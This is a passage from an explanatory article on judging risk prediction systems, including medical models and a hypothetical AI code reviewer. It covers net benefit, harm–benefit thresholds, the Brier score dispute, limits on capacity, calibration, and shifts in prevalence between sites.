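All the models ranked the cases well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. Without instructions about priorities, the models other than ChatGPT Health caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates from 12% to 28%. Even a model with the worst figure from each range would have caught about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and made 92 more needless referrals. That is about three needless referrals for each additional emergency caught, which most patients would probably accept.

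The harm–benefit ratio does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies than the service had, without making more needless referrals. Changing the ratio alone would have increased both the emergencies caught and the needless referrals. The service's decisions were therefore probably also inconsistent with the model's own probabilities, though nobody outside the company can check because that version is no longer available.

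Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic could reasonably choose different ones. They recommend stating the ratio explicitly. Doing so worked well for GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering, but had little effect on GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models when their reasoning was off or minimal. Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough when the ratio was extreme. An organisation that writes a ratio into its instructions should therefore test whether the model follows it.

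### Reporting a verdict over a range

Since the ratio is uncertain, a verdict should cover a range of thresholds. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues took 5% as the probability below which advanced surgery would never be justified, and 40% as the probability above which conservative surgery would never be justified. People can often set these two limits even if they cannot name an exact ratio.

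Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, point out that a range of harm–benefit ratios complicates the analysis only if the ranking of the options changes within that range.

When the ranking does change, it is most useful to report the threshold at which it changes. Suppose the company puts its threshold between 5% and 20% and is choosing between the two AI reviewers, whose net benefit is equal at 10%. The company doesn't need an exact ratio to choose. It only has to decide whether catching a flaw is worth more or less than nine needless reviews. If it is worth more, the company should buy the second reviewer, which flags more changes. If it is worth less, the company should buy the first.

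If the answer is "about nine", the company might as well buy the cheaper reviewer, because at thresholds of 9% and 11% the difference between the two is worth only about one flaw per 1,000 changes. If the answer depends on the software, the company could buy both. The choice is harder if it must use one reviewer for everything, because it then needs some way to combine the results at different thresholds.

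### The dispute over averaging

The Brier score averages regret over all thresholds. Assel and colleagues argued against using it to choose which test or model doctors use. In one of their examples, a surgeon must decide whether to remove lymph nodes to which a cancer may have spread. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients, and missing it is far worse than removing the nodes needlessly. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The sensitive test is clearly preferable, and at a threshold of 5% its net benefit is 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the specific one. But the Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.14 for the specific test and 0.41 for the sensitive one.

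Assel and colleagues blamed the score's dependence on prevalence. Most patients do not have the disease, so a highly specific test makes fewer errors in total. Flores and colleagues took the criticism to be that the score gives weight to thresholds no surgeon would consider. Both explanations fit the example. For a test with only a yes-or-no result, regret changes linearly with the threshold, so its average over a range equals its value at the midpoint.

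| Thresholds averaged | Midpoint | Regret of the sensitive test | Regret of the specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.070 |
| 5% to 15% | 10% | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The figures in the first row are exactly half the Brier scores that Assel and colleagues reported. In the second row, which covers only thresholds a surgeon might have, the sensitive test is better.

Flores and colleagues propose a bounded Brier score that does this for any model. The user chooses the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, a and b. Every prediction below a is raised to a, and every prediction above b is lowered to b, because differences outside the range cannot affect a decision within it. Each outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, becomes a or b in the same way. For a given range, average regret is then proportional to

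average of (outcome − clipped prediction)² − average of (outcome − clipped outcome)²

The second term removes the error that clipping would cause even for a perfect model. When Flores and colleagues reanalysed Assel's examples, the bounded score ranked the tests and models in much the same order as net benefit at 5% did. In their own example of breast cancer treatment, the same model ranked first when they moved the limits moderately.

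The two sides partly agree. Neither recommends the ordinary Brier score for choosing a model when only a narrow range of thresholds is plausible. Assel and colleagues had not examined versions of the score that weight the two errors differently, but they accepted that such a version might have good properties.

The bounded score gives every threshold in the range equal weight. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, instead weight each threshold by how common it is among the people making the decision. They estimate these weights from past cases, using each patient's predicted risk and whether the surgeon operated. Their procedure starts with equal weights and adjusts them repeatedly until they stop changing. In a simulation, it recovered the true distribution of thresholds after 100 rounds.

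That simulation assumed that surgeons operate exactly when the predicted risk reaches their threshold. Real surgeons may rely on information that the model lacks, which would make the method's estimate of their threshold wrong. The method also uses past practice as the standard, so if surgeons have been operating too readily, the weights will reflect that.

The exact weights given to different thresholds may not matter much. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) compares several weight distributions on real data. Two that put most of their weight on low thresholds, with average thresholds of 17% and 20%, ranked the models in the same order. Weighting all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally gave a different order. Flores and colleagues still prefer a simple range, because doctors can rarely justify the spread of a full distribution.

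Deciding how common each threshold is does not determine how much is at stake at each one. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) object, as Millard and colleagues do, that averaging net benefit assumes a true positive is worth the same to everyone.

This assumption can determine which product the company buys. Suppose half its changes are to the payment system, where its threshold is 5%, and half are to internal tools, where it is 20%. Suppose also that each reviewer performs equally well on both. The table shows the average advantage per change under three assumptions.

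| What is the same for both kinds of software | Better reviewer | Average advantage per change |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit of catching a flaw ($900), as in averaging net benefit | First | $3.26 |
| Harm plus benefit ($1,000), as in averaging regret | First | $2.50 |
| The harm of a needless review ($100) | Second | $2.50 |

The last assumption is the realistic one here. An engineer's time costs the same whatever the software, but a flaw in the payment system does more damage than a flaw elsewhere. A simple average of either net benefit or regret would lead the company to buy the wrong reviewer.

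The continuous net benefit avoids this by making the user state how important each threshold is. It adds up the following quantity over the relevant thresholds:

w × (TP/t − FP/(1 − t))

Here TP and FP are true and false positives per case, and the weight w is HB/(H + B). Since t = H/(H + B), each term equals TP × B − FP × H, the actual gain at that threshold. When thresholds vary between people, the weight also includes the share of people at each threshold. The weight is large only when both the harm and the benefit are large, so decisions with little at stake get little weight.

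The method assumes that a model performs equally well for people with different thresholds. It also requires at least a rough idea of how harms and benefits change across the range of thresholds, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say the result loses its clinical meaning without one. They tested the method on four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease. For decisions about lifestyle advice and monitoring, the fullest model had a continuous net benefit of 8.3 true positives per 100 people, compared with 7.3 for a smaller model. A plain average of net benefit over thresholds from 5% to 10% gave nearly the same figures, 8.5 and 7.7, and the same ranking, so the extra work would not have changed the choice in this case. The researchers recommend using the measure alongside decision curves, never as a replacement.

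### When capacity is limited

Net benefit calculations normally treat each case separately, assuming that examining one change never prevents the engineer from examining another. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) consider settings where resources are limited, such as a hospital with only three free intensive care beds. They call the net benefit that remains under such a limit the realized net benefit.

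Suppose the engineer has time for only 85 reviews per 1,000 changes, but the first AI reviewer flags 170, of which 80 have a flaw. If the engineer reviews flagged changes in the order they arrive, they will miss about half of these flaws. Reviewing the changes with the highest probabilities of a flaw first is better. Suppose the top 85 include 60 of the flaws.

| | Flaws caught | Needless reviews | Net benefit at 10% |
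|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 90 | 0.070 |
| 85 reviews, in order of arrival | 40 | 45 | 0.035 |
| 85 reviews, highest probabilities first | 60 | 25 | 0.057 |

A needless review now also takes the place of one that might have caught a flaw. The effective cutoff is the flaw probability of the last change the engineer has time to review, even if the company's own threshold is lower. If fewer than 85 changes reach the company's threshold, that threshold still applies, and the engineer should leave some of the review time unused.

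A limit on reviews can also make a system more worthwhile. At a threshold of 2%, examining every change was better than using the AI reviewer. But if there is time for only 85 reviews, the realistic alternative to the AI reviewer is to examine 85 changes at random, which would catch only eight or nine flaws.

The ratio also matters less when choosing between systems. If two systems both fill all 85 places, the one that catches more flaws causes fewer needless reviews. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit therefore ranks systems in the same order as sensitivity or positive predictive value when the quota is known.

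Sometimes an organisation can exceed the limit at extra cost. In Singh and colleagues' example, a hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients. This recovers some of the lost net benefit, but with a higher penalty for false positives. The software company might hire a contractor who costs an extra $200 per review. A contractor's review is worthwhile only if p × $900 − (1 − p) × $100 exceeds $200, which requires p, the probability of a flaw, to be above 30%. If the engineer works in order of arrival, 47% of the 85 remaining flagged changes have a flaw, and hiring the contractor raises net benefit from 0.035 to 0.051. If the engineer takes the highest probabilities first, only 24% of the remaining changes have a flaw, and sending them all to the contractor would lose money.

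The tighter the capacity limit, the more often it determines the cutoff. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) calculates cutoffs under fixed budgets, and the budget determined the cutoff in 81% of 9,000 cases. The cutoffs preferred without a limit would have required about four times as many interventions as the budget allowed.

The best number of people to flag also depends on how people respond to a flag. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a perfect model ranks 100 people by their need for a service. People who are flagged have a 60% chance of requesting the service, and the others have a 10% chance. If there are more requests than places, the provider chooses among them at random. With 40 places, flagging the top 40 people produces only 30 requests on average, and the best policy is to flag 60. With 10 places, it is best to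 flag about 30, because more flags would bring in less needy people who might take places from people who need the service more.

In this example, unused places matter much more than crowding. With 40 places, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the expected number who need the service and get it from 21 to 26. With 10 places, flagging 30 instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. The losses can be larger in practice. In a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used cutoffs lost up to 40% of the benefit available from the best cutoff. They measured benefit as the number of true positives served, so a false positive counted as harmful only if it took someone else's place.

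## How miscalibrated probabilities change the verdict

A threshold is a level of actual risk, but the engineer sees only the probability that the AI reviewer reports. Suppose the company's threshold is 10% and the reviewer's probabilities are too high, so that only 5% of the changes marked "10%" have a flaw. An engineer who examines every change marked 10% or more is then using a threshold of 5%. For changes at the cutoff, the engineer does 19 needless reviews per flaw found, although the company decided that finding a flaw is worth only nine. The same problem arises with any system that reports a probability, including a language model that reports its confidence.

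AUC does not detect this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular models, QRISK2 and a version of Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. But at the traditional 20% cutoff, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk, so a Framingham estimate of 20% corresponded to an actual risk below the 20% meant to justify treatment.

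Miscalibration also misleads a buyer who has no record of outcomes and estimates net benefit from the probabilities alone. Suppose the 170 changes that the AI reviewer flags have an average stated probability of 60%, when in fact 47% have a flaw. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* splits net benefit into two parts:

Net benefit = share flagged/(1 − t) × [(average stated probability − t) + (observed frequency − average stated probability)]

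Both averages cover only flagged cases. At a threshold of 10%, the first part is 0.094 and the second is −0.024, so the buyer would expect a net benefit of 0.094 but get 0.07.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

Statisticians usually describe miscalibration by fitting an equation to test data:

logit(observed frequency) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). For a well-calibrated model, a is 0 and b is 1. The calibration slope is b, and the calibration intercept is the value of a that fits best when b is fixed at 1.

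A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one means it underestimates risk. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, which statisticians call overfitting because the usual cause is a model too complex for the amount of training data. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are too close to the average, or underfitted. The table gives an example of each case and shows how many changes would actually have a flaw. The two examples with a wrong slope assume that a predicted probability of 10% is correct.

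| | Stated 1% | Stated 10% | Stated 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation (stated odds twice the true odds) | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| Underestimation (stated odds half the true odds) | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| Overfitting (slope 0.5) | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Underfitting (slope 2) | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

A model can also become miscalibrated because the world changes. Van Calster and colleagues mention models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. European clinics now transfer fewer embryos at a time and have better methods of freezing them, so probabilities based on older treatments may no longer be accurate.

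### When miscalibration makes a system harmful

In *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), Van Calster and Vickers used simulations to test when miscalibration makes a model worse than one of the default strategies. They generated 500,000 cases for each setting, with event rates of 1%, 20% or 70% and AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. Because they had created the data, they could calculate the true risks and then distort them. They kept the cases in the same order, so the AUC did not change. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit, but by less when the AUC was high.

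The paper's main example has an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. The figures below follow from that set-up when the stated odds are 2.7 times too high (an intercept of −1) or too low (an intercept of 1).

| Threshold | Calibrated | Overestimating | Underestimating | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.158 (act on every case) |
| 20% | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 (either) |
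| 40% | 0.026 | −0.029 | 0.010 | 0 (act on no case) |

At a threshold of 40%, the overestimating model flags so many low-risk cases that only 36% of those flagged have the event, so using it is worse than acting on no case. At 5%, the underestimating model leaves so many cases unflagged that about 7% of them have the event, so acting on every case is better. Overestimation does little harm at 5% because it only brings the model closer to acting on every case, which is nearly the best policy at that threshold.

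In general, underestimation could make a model harmful at thresholds below the event rate, and overestimation could make it harmful at thresholds above it. Overfitting could make a model harmful at thresholds on either side of the event rate, since it makes low risk estimates too low and high ones too high. Underfitting never made a model harmful. When an underfitted model gives a case a high probability, the true risk is even higher, so acting is still right.

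Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit was less sensitive to miscalibration at thresholds near the event rate, most clearly for overfitted and underfitted models, whose probabilities are about right there. General over- or underestimation can still cause a considerable loss there. In the table, the loss is 0.028 at a threshold of 20%, but the model remains useful because its lead over the defaults was largest at that threshold before the miscalibration.

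Published models show the same pattern. The Framingham model was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above, well over the share of people who developed cardiovascular disease (6.6% of women and 8.7% of men). In a study of men referred for a prostate biopsy, 40.7% had cancer. One model underestimated their risk and was harmful at some thresholds below 40.7%, while another overestimated it and was harmful at some thresholds above 40.7%.

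A more recent example is a diabetes model trained on one American health survey and tested on another. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), it overestimated risk by 10 to 15 percentage points in the tenth of people with the highest predictions. Its net benefit was positive at thresholds from 10% to about 18% and negative above that. The paper attributes the negative net benefit to overestimation producing more false alarms than true detections. But at a threshold of 18%, one detection is worth about 4.6 false alarms, so there must have been more than 4.6 false alarms for each detection.

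### The testicular cancer model

Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model on real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the back of the abdomen in case the nodes still contain tumour. If the tissue is benign, the operation doesn't help the patient. The researchers used data from 150 patients in Norway to fit a model that predicts whether the tissue is benign, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana.

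The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope in the new patients was 0.53, a sign of serious overfitting. Benign tissue was also less common (27% compared with 52%), which alone can make stated probabilities too high. The model did worse than treating every case as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than treating none as positive at thresholds from 65% to 90%.

The higher thresholds are probably the ones that matter to patients, because a positive prediction here is a reason not to operate, and most surgeons would want to be fairly sure the tissue is benign before leaving it in place. At those thresholds, following the model would have been worse than operating on everyone.

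When the researchers recalibrated the model, its net benefit no longer fell below either default. However, they derived the correction from the same 315 patients they used to evaluate it, so it might work less well in new patients.

Miscalibration can also reverse a comparison between two models. In another simulation, adding a second predictor raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, but when the two-predictor model was miscalibrated, it had lower net benefit than the original at some thresholds. Differences in calibration can easily mislead a company choosing between vendors. If one vendor adjusts its product to the company's data and the other does not, the first may look better only because its probabilities were corrected.

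### How much calibration is enough

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016). A model that meets one level also meets the less demanding ones.

| Level | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated probability equals the event rate | Compare the two figures |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Fit the equation above |
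| Moderate | Of the cases with any given stated probability, that share has the event | Plot observed frequency against stated probability |
| Strong | The probability is right for every combination of the model's inputs | Compare frequencies for each combination, which is rarely possible |

Mean calibration is very easy to achieve. If an AI reviewer gave a random half of the changes a probability of 0% and the other half 20%, the average would match the true rate of 10%, but the probabilities would be worthless. Weak calibration is more demanding, but a standard logistic regression always has it on its own training data, even if it leaves out an important interaction between inputs. A good calibration intercept and slope are therefore informative only on new data.

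Strong calibration is unrealistic. Van Calster and colleagues simulated a model that had the correct mathematical form and only four inputs, each with three possible values. When they trained it on 10,000 cases and tested it on another 10,000, the stated and observed risks still differed for many of the 81 combinations of inputs. The two agreed almost perfectly only when the training and test sets each had 10 million cases.

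Moderate calibration is enough to rule out harm. Every flagged case has a stated probability of at least t. If the probabilities are moderately calibrated, each group of cases with the same stated probability has the event at that rate, so the event rate among all flagged cases is also at least t. By the same argument, the rate among unflagged cases is no higher than t. These are the two conditions for a system to be at least as good as both defaults. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) proves the stronger result that no other fixed cutoff gives a moderately calibrated model a higher expected net benefit than t.

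The guarantee concerns expected net benefit, so a model could still do worse than a default by chance in a particular sample. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the model's net benefit is as high as it could be. In one simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a strongly calibrated model had higher net benefit than a moderately calibrated one because it distinguished between cases that the other gave the same probability.

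However, moderate calibration is not necessary. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* gives the example of a model that assigns a risk of 80% to half the patients and 20% to the rest, when the true risks are 90% and 10%. All its probabilities are wrong, but it is no worse than either default at any threshold.

Probabilities that are accurate near t can be enough for a single decision. Miscalibration causes a wrong decision only when the stated and true risks are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the AI reviewer assigns a 90% risk to changes whose true risk is 60%, a company with a 10% threshold should examine them either way. As long as true risk always rises with stated risk, a model that is correct at t puts every case on the right side of it. The overfitted reviewer in the earlier table would therefore cause no wrong decisions at this company, although it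 would cause some at a company whose threshold was 1% or 50%.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 cases with the event and 100 without it to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a calibration plot. The company's 1,000 old changes include 100 flaws, which is enough for the intercept and slope but not for a reliable plot.

### Correcting the probabilities or moving the cutoff

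If a company knows how its system is miscalibrated, it can either correct the probabilities or change the cutoff. For a single decision, the two are equivalent. Suppose the company wants to flag changes with a true risk of 10% or more, but its AI reviewer's odds are twice the true odds. A true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, so the reviewer's odds would be 2/9, which is a probability of about 18%. The company should therefore flag changes when the reviewer's probability is 18% or more, but still use a harm–benefit ratio of 1/9 to calculate net benefit.

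Correcting the probabilities is better when several people with different thresholds use them, or when people read them directly. The simplest correction changes only the intercept, which restores mean calibration. Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) also changes the slope, which restores weak calibration. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors, since it assumes only that true risk never falls as predicted risk rises. None of these methods improves the ranking. That requires refitting the model, which takes more data.

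Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that researchers chose to refit. They had developed it on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of only 0.63. Refitting improved the calibration. The company with the AI reviewer should likewise measure the error on its own changes before deciding which way to correct it.

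### Choosing a cutoff when the direction of the error is unknown

Sometimes a company knows only roughly how large the error might be. Rothblum and Yona choose the cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret when stated probabilities could be wrong by up to α in either direction. Regret here is the net benefit lost compared with the best fixed cutoff in hindsight.

For a single change with a true flaw probability of q, the average gain from review is qB − (1 − q)H, which equals (q − t)(H + B). If the company uses a cutoff of j, a change just below j goes unreviewed, but its true probability could be as high as j + α, so the loss could be proportional to j + α − t. A change at j gets a review, but its true probability could be as low as j − α, so the loss could be proportional to t − j + α. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens at j = t. An error that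 could go in either direction is therefore usually no reason to move the cutoff.

The exception is a threshold near 0 or 100%. If j is smaller than α, the true risk cannot be as low as j − α, because that would be negative. The most that a needless review can lose is then proportional to t. Setting j + α − t equal to t gives j = 2t − α. The same reasoning applies at the other end, and the full rule is:

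| Threshold | Best cutoff |
|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | 0 (act on every case) |
| α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| α to 1 − α | t |
| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 (act on no case) |

For the payment system, where the threshold is 5%, an error of up to 5 percentage points changes nothing. The cutoff falls to 4% if the error could be 6 points and to 2% if it could be 8. If it could be 10 or more, the company should examine every change.

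When α limits only the average error, the rule is more cautious because a few cases could have much larger errors. For thresholds below α, the cutoff is 1 + α − α/t, or the lowest possible value if this result is negative. With a threshold of 5% and an average error of up to 6 points, the company should examine everything.

Rothblum and Yona tested the rules on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. The rule based on the largest error often lowered net benefit, because that error tended to come from a few high-risk patients and was largely irrelevant to the rest. The rule based on average error did better. It helped when they trained the model on little data, but with more training data, assuming too large an error greatly reduced net benefit. Like the ordinary Brier score, their averages gave equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%.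 The method is best kept for cases where a company has no outcomes from its own setting, since even a modest sample may show whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be moderately calibrated overall and still harm every group that uses it. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%.

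| | Stated risk | Number | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

Of the 50 people with a stated risk of 80%, 40 have the event, and of the 50 with a stated risk of 20%, 10 do. The model is therefore calibrated, and its net benefit is 0.30. But the men it flags have a risk below the threshold, and the women it leaves out have a risk above it. Treating every woman and no man, without using the model, would have a higher net benefit of 0.34.

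The brain injury data contain a milder version of this problem. Rothblum and Yona trained a model without an input for whether patients had hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia and was harmful for them at some thresholds. The cautious cutoff for an average error of 20 points removed nearly all of this harm. Recalibrating the model separately for these patients would address the cause.

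If a model is calibrated within each group and errors have the same consequences for everyone, the same threshold is best for all groups. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether special training methods could do better than ordinary training on all patients. The alternatives were training separately for each group, penalising differences between groups, and concentrating on the group with the worst results. The models used American insurance records to predict patients' ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and fatal heart disease. Doctors use this risk to decide who should take statins.

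Some of the alternatives to ordinary training had slightly higher net benefit for some groups at the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. With the cutoffs adjusted for miscalibration, none did better than ordinary training for any group. The alternatives had gained only because they were better calibrated near the threshold, and changing the cutoff could produce the same gain more simply.

Pfohl and colleagues also trained models to have similar sensitivity and false-alarm rates in every group, a common fairness standard called equalized odds. When they enforced this strongly, net benefit fell for every group. More of the loss came from distorted probabilities than from worse ranking. Adjusting the cutoffs recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again. This is expected when a disease is more common in one group. A larger share of that group is above any given threshold,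 including some people who will never develop the disease, so its sensitivity and false-alarm rate both tend to be higher.

Comparing net benefit between groups requires care for a similar reason. The maximum net benefit is the prevalence, so a group with more disease can have a higher net benefit even if the model works less well for it. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) proposes an extended version of net benefit for such comparisons. The paper raises the concern that requiring strictly equal performance may make a model worse for the groups it serves best without helping the others.

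Calibration is not a complete test of fairness, since a model can be calibrated for a group without distinguishing its high-risk members from its low-risk ones. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the records are equally accurate for everyone. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model calibrated to the recorded diagnoses will underestimate that group's risk, and the error won't appear in a calibration plot based on the same records.

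## How prevalence changes the verdict from one site to another

A system can stop being worthwhile even if it distinguishes the two kinds of case as well as before. Suppose the company also wants to use the AI reviewer on a mature codebase where only 1% of changes have a flaw, compared with 10% in the original. Sensitivity is still 80% and specificity 90%.

| Per 1,000 changes | Original codebase | Mature codebase |
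|---|---|---|
| Changes with a flaw | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 80 | 8 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7.5% |
| Useful range | 2.4% to 47% | 0.2% to 7.5% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.070 | −0.003 |

On the mature codebase, the reviewer raises slightly more false alarms than before but catches only a tenth as many flaws. The positive predictive value is now below the company's 10% threshold, so even the flagged changes aren't worth examining. Per 1,000 changes, the flags would save $7,200 by catching flaws but cost $9,900 in needless reviews.

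Prevalence can also change which of two systems is better. At this threshold, the two vendors' reviewers had equal net benefit on the original codebase. On the mature one, the second vendor's product would have a net benefit of −0.013, compared with −0.003 for the first's. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal among detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector would have a positive predictive value of 57%, but an ensemble of several detectors would have only 13%.

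A prevalence of 1% is realistic for code. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a million commits (recorded code changes) from the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel. FFmpeg had one commit that introduced a vulnerability for every 17 that did not. For Linux, the paper gives two different ratios, 1 to 217 and 1 to 127, both below 1%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted a commit as safe unless they could trace a known vulnerability to it.

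Developers usually tested vulnerability detectors on data in which about half the commits were vulnerable. On a dataset of 8,975 vulnerable and 11,299 safe commits, one detector, CodeJIT, found 80% of the vulnerable commits with a positive predictive value of 90%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 40% on FFmpeg and 5% to 8% on Linux, because vulnerable commits are rarer in both projects.

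### What a stricter cutoff can recover

Following a system's flags is better than acting on no case when

sensitivity/(1 − specificity) > t/(1 − t) × (1 − π)/π

The left-hand side is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the system flags a case with the event as a case without it. For the AI reviewer it is 0.8/0.1 = 8. At a threshold of 10%, the ratio must exceed 1/9 × 9 = 1 in the original codebase and 1/9 × 99 = 11 in the mature one.

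A stricter cutoff usually has a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose that at one such cutoff the reviewer catches only 50% of flaws but has a specificity of 99%, giving a ratio of 50. In 1,000 changes to the mature codebase, it would catch 5 of the 10 flaws and raise about 10 false alarms. The net benefit would be 0.005 − 0.0099 × 1/9 = 0.0039, so the reviewer would be worth using again. But this is only 39% of the maximum of 0.01, compared with 70% on the original codebase. If the product gave only a yes or no at its original cutoff, the company should leave it switched off for the mature codebase.

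### Correcting the probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the correct cutoff if the reviewer's probabilities were accurate on the original codebase. Where π is the old prevalence and π′ is the new one,

corrected odds = stated odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Going from 10% to 1% multiplies the odds by (1/99)/(1/9) = 1/11.

| Stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 3.8% |
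| 50% | 8.3% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 90% | 45% |

If the company leaves the stated probabilities uncorrected, it should raise its cutoff to 55%. Correcting them is the same as adding log(1/11), or −2.4, to the calibration intercept.

The advantage of this method is that it requires only an estimate of the new prevalence. The company could get one by having an engineer examine a random sample of changes. It could also work backwards from the share of changes that the reviewer flags:

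π′ = (share flagged − (1 − specificity))/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the reviewer flags 10.7% of changes, the estimated prevalence is 0.007/0.7 = 1%. But when the event is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. A value of 89% instead of 90% would make the estimate negative.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image tasks. The researchers trained neural networks on each task, then resampled the test images to make some classes up to ten times as common as others. Calibration error grew with the size of the shift. Temperature scaling, a popular method that changes only the slope, did not solve the problem, but a method that also used the new prevalences kept the error close to zero. In tasks with two classes, this second method reduced the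 average loss from errors by 25% compared with no recalibration, and it still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that cases of each class look the same at both sites and only their proportions differ, which statisticians call label shift. Godau and colleagues created their shifts by resampling the same images, so the assumption held by design. For the AI reviewer, the assumption is that flaws are as easy to detect in the mature codebase as in the original one, and that sound changes are equally likely to cause a false alarm in both.

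Flores and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the class produces the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. It is wrong when the inputs explain the difference in prevalence. Suppose flaws are rarer in the mature codebase only because more of its changes are minor edits, which the reviewer already rates as low-risk. The reviewer's probabilities are then already correct, and dividing the odds by 11 would make a real risk of 10% look like 1%. The company can check for this by seeing whether the reviewer's average probability on the mature codebase is already about 1%.

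The assumption also fails if the test cases were unusual. In the balanced tests of vulnerability detectors, the "safe" commits were all fixes for vulnerabilities, which are quite different from ordinary commits. Nguyen and colleagues tested JIT-Fine, the best detector on balanced data, on all types of commit. The area under its precision–recall curve fell from 0.96 to 0.11 on FFmpeg and was 0.005 on Linux. A random ordering would give an area roughly equal to the prevalence, so JIT-Fine was probably no better than chance on Linux. Correcting its balanced results for prevalence would have made it look far more useful than it was.

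One medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using the same cutoff for everyone. The last column shows the positive predictive value expected if every age group had the overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6%.

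| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Actual positive predictive value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 3% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 12% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 27% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but an alert was less likely to be right in the oldest group. The model flagged nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis, probably because other illnesses raised their scores.

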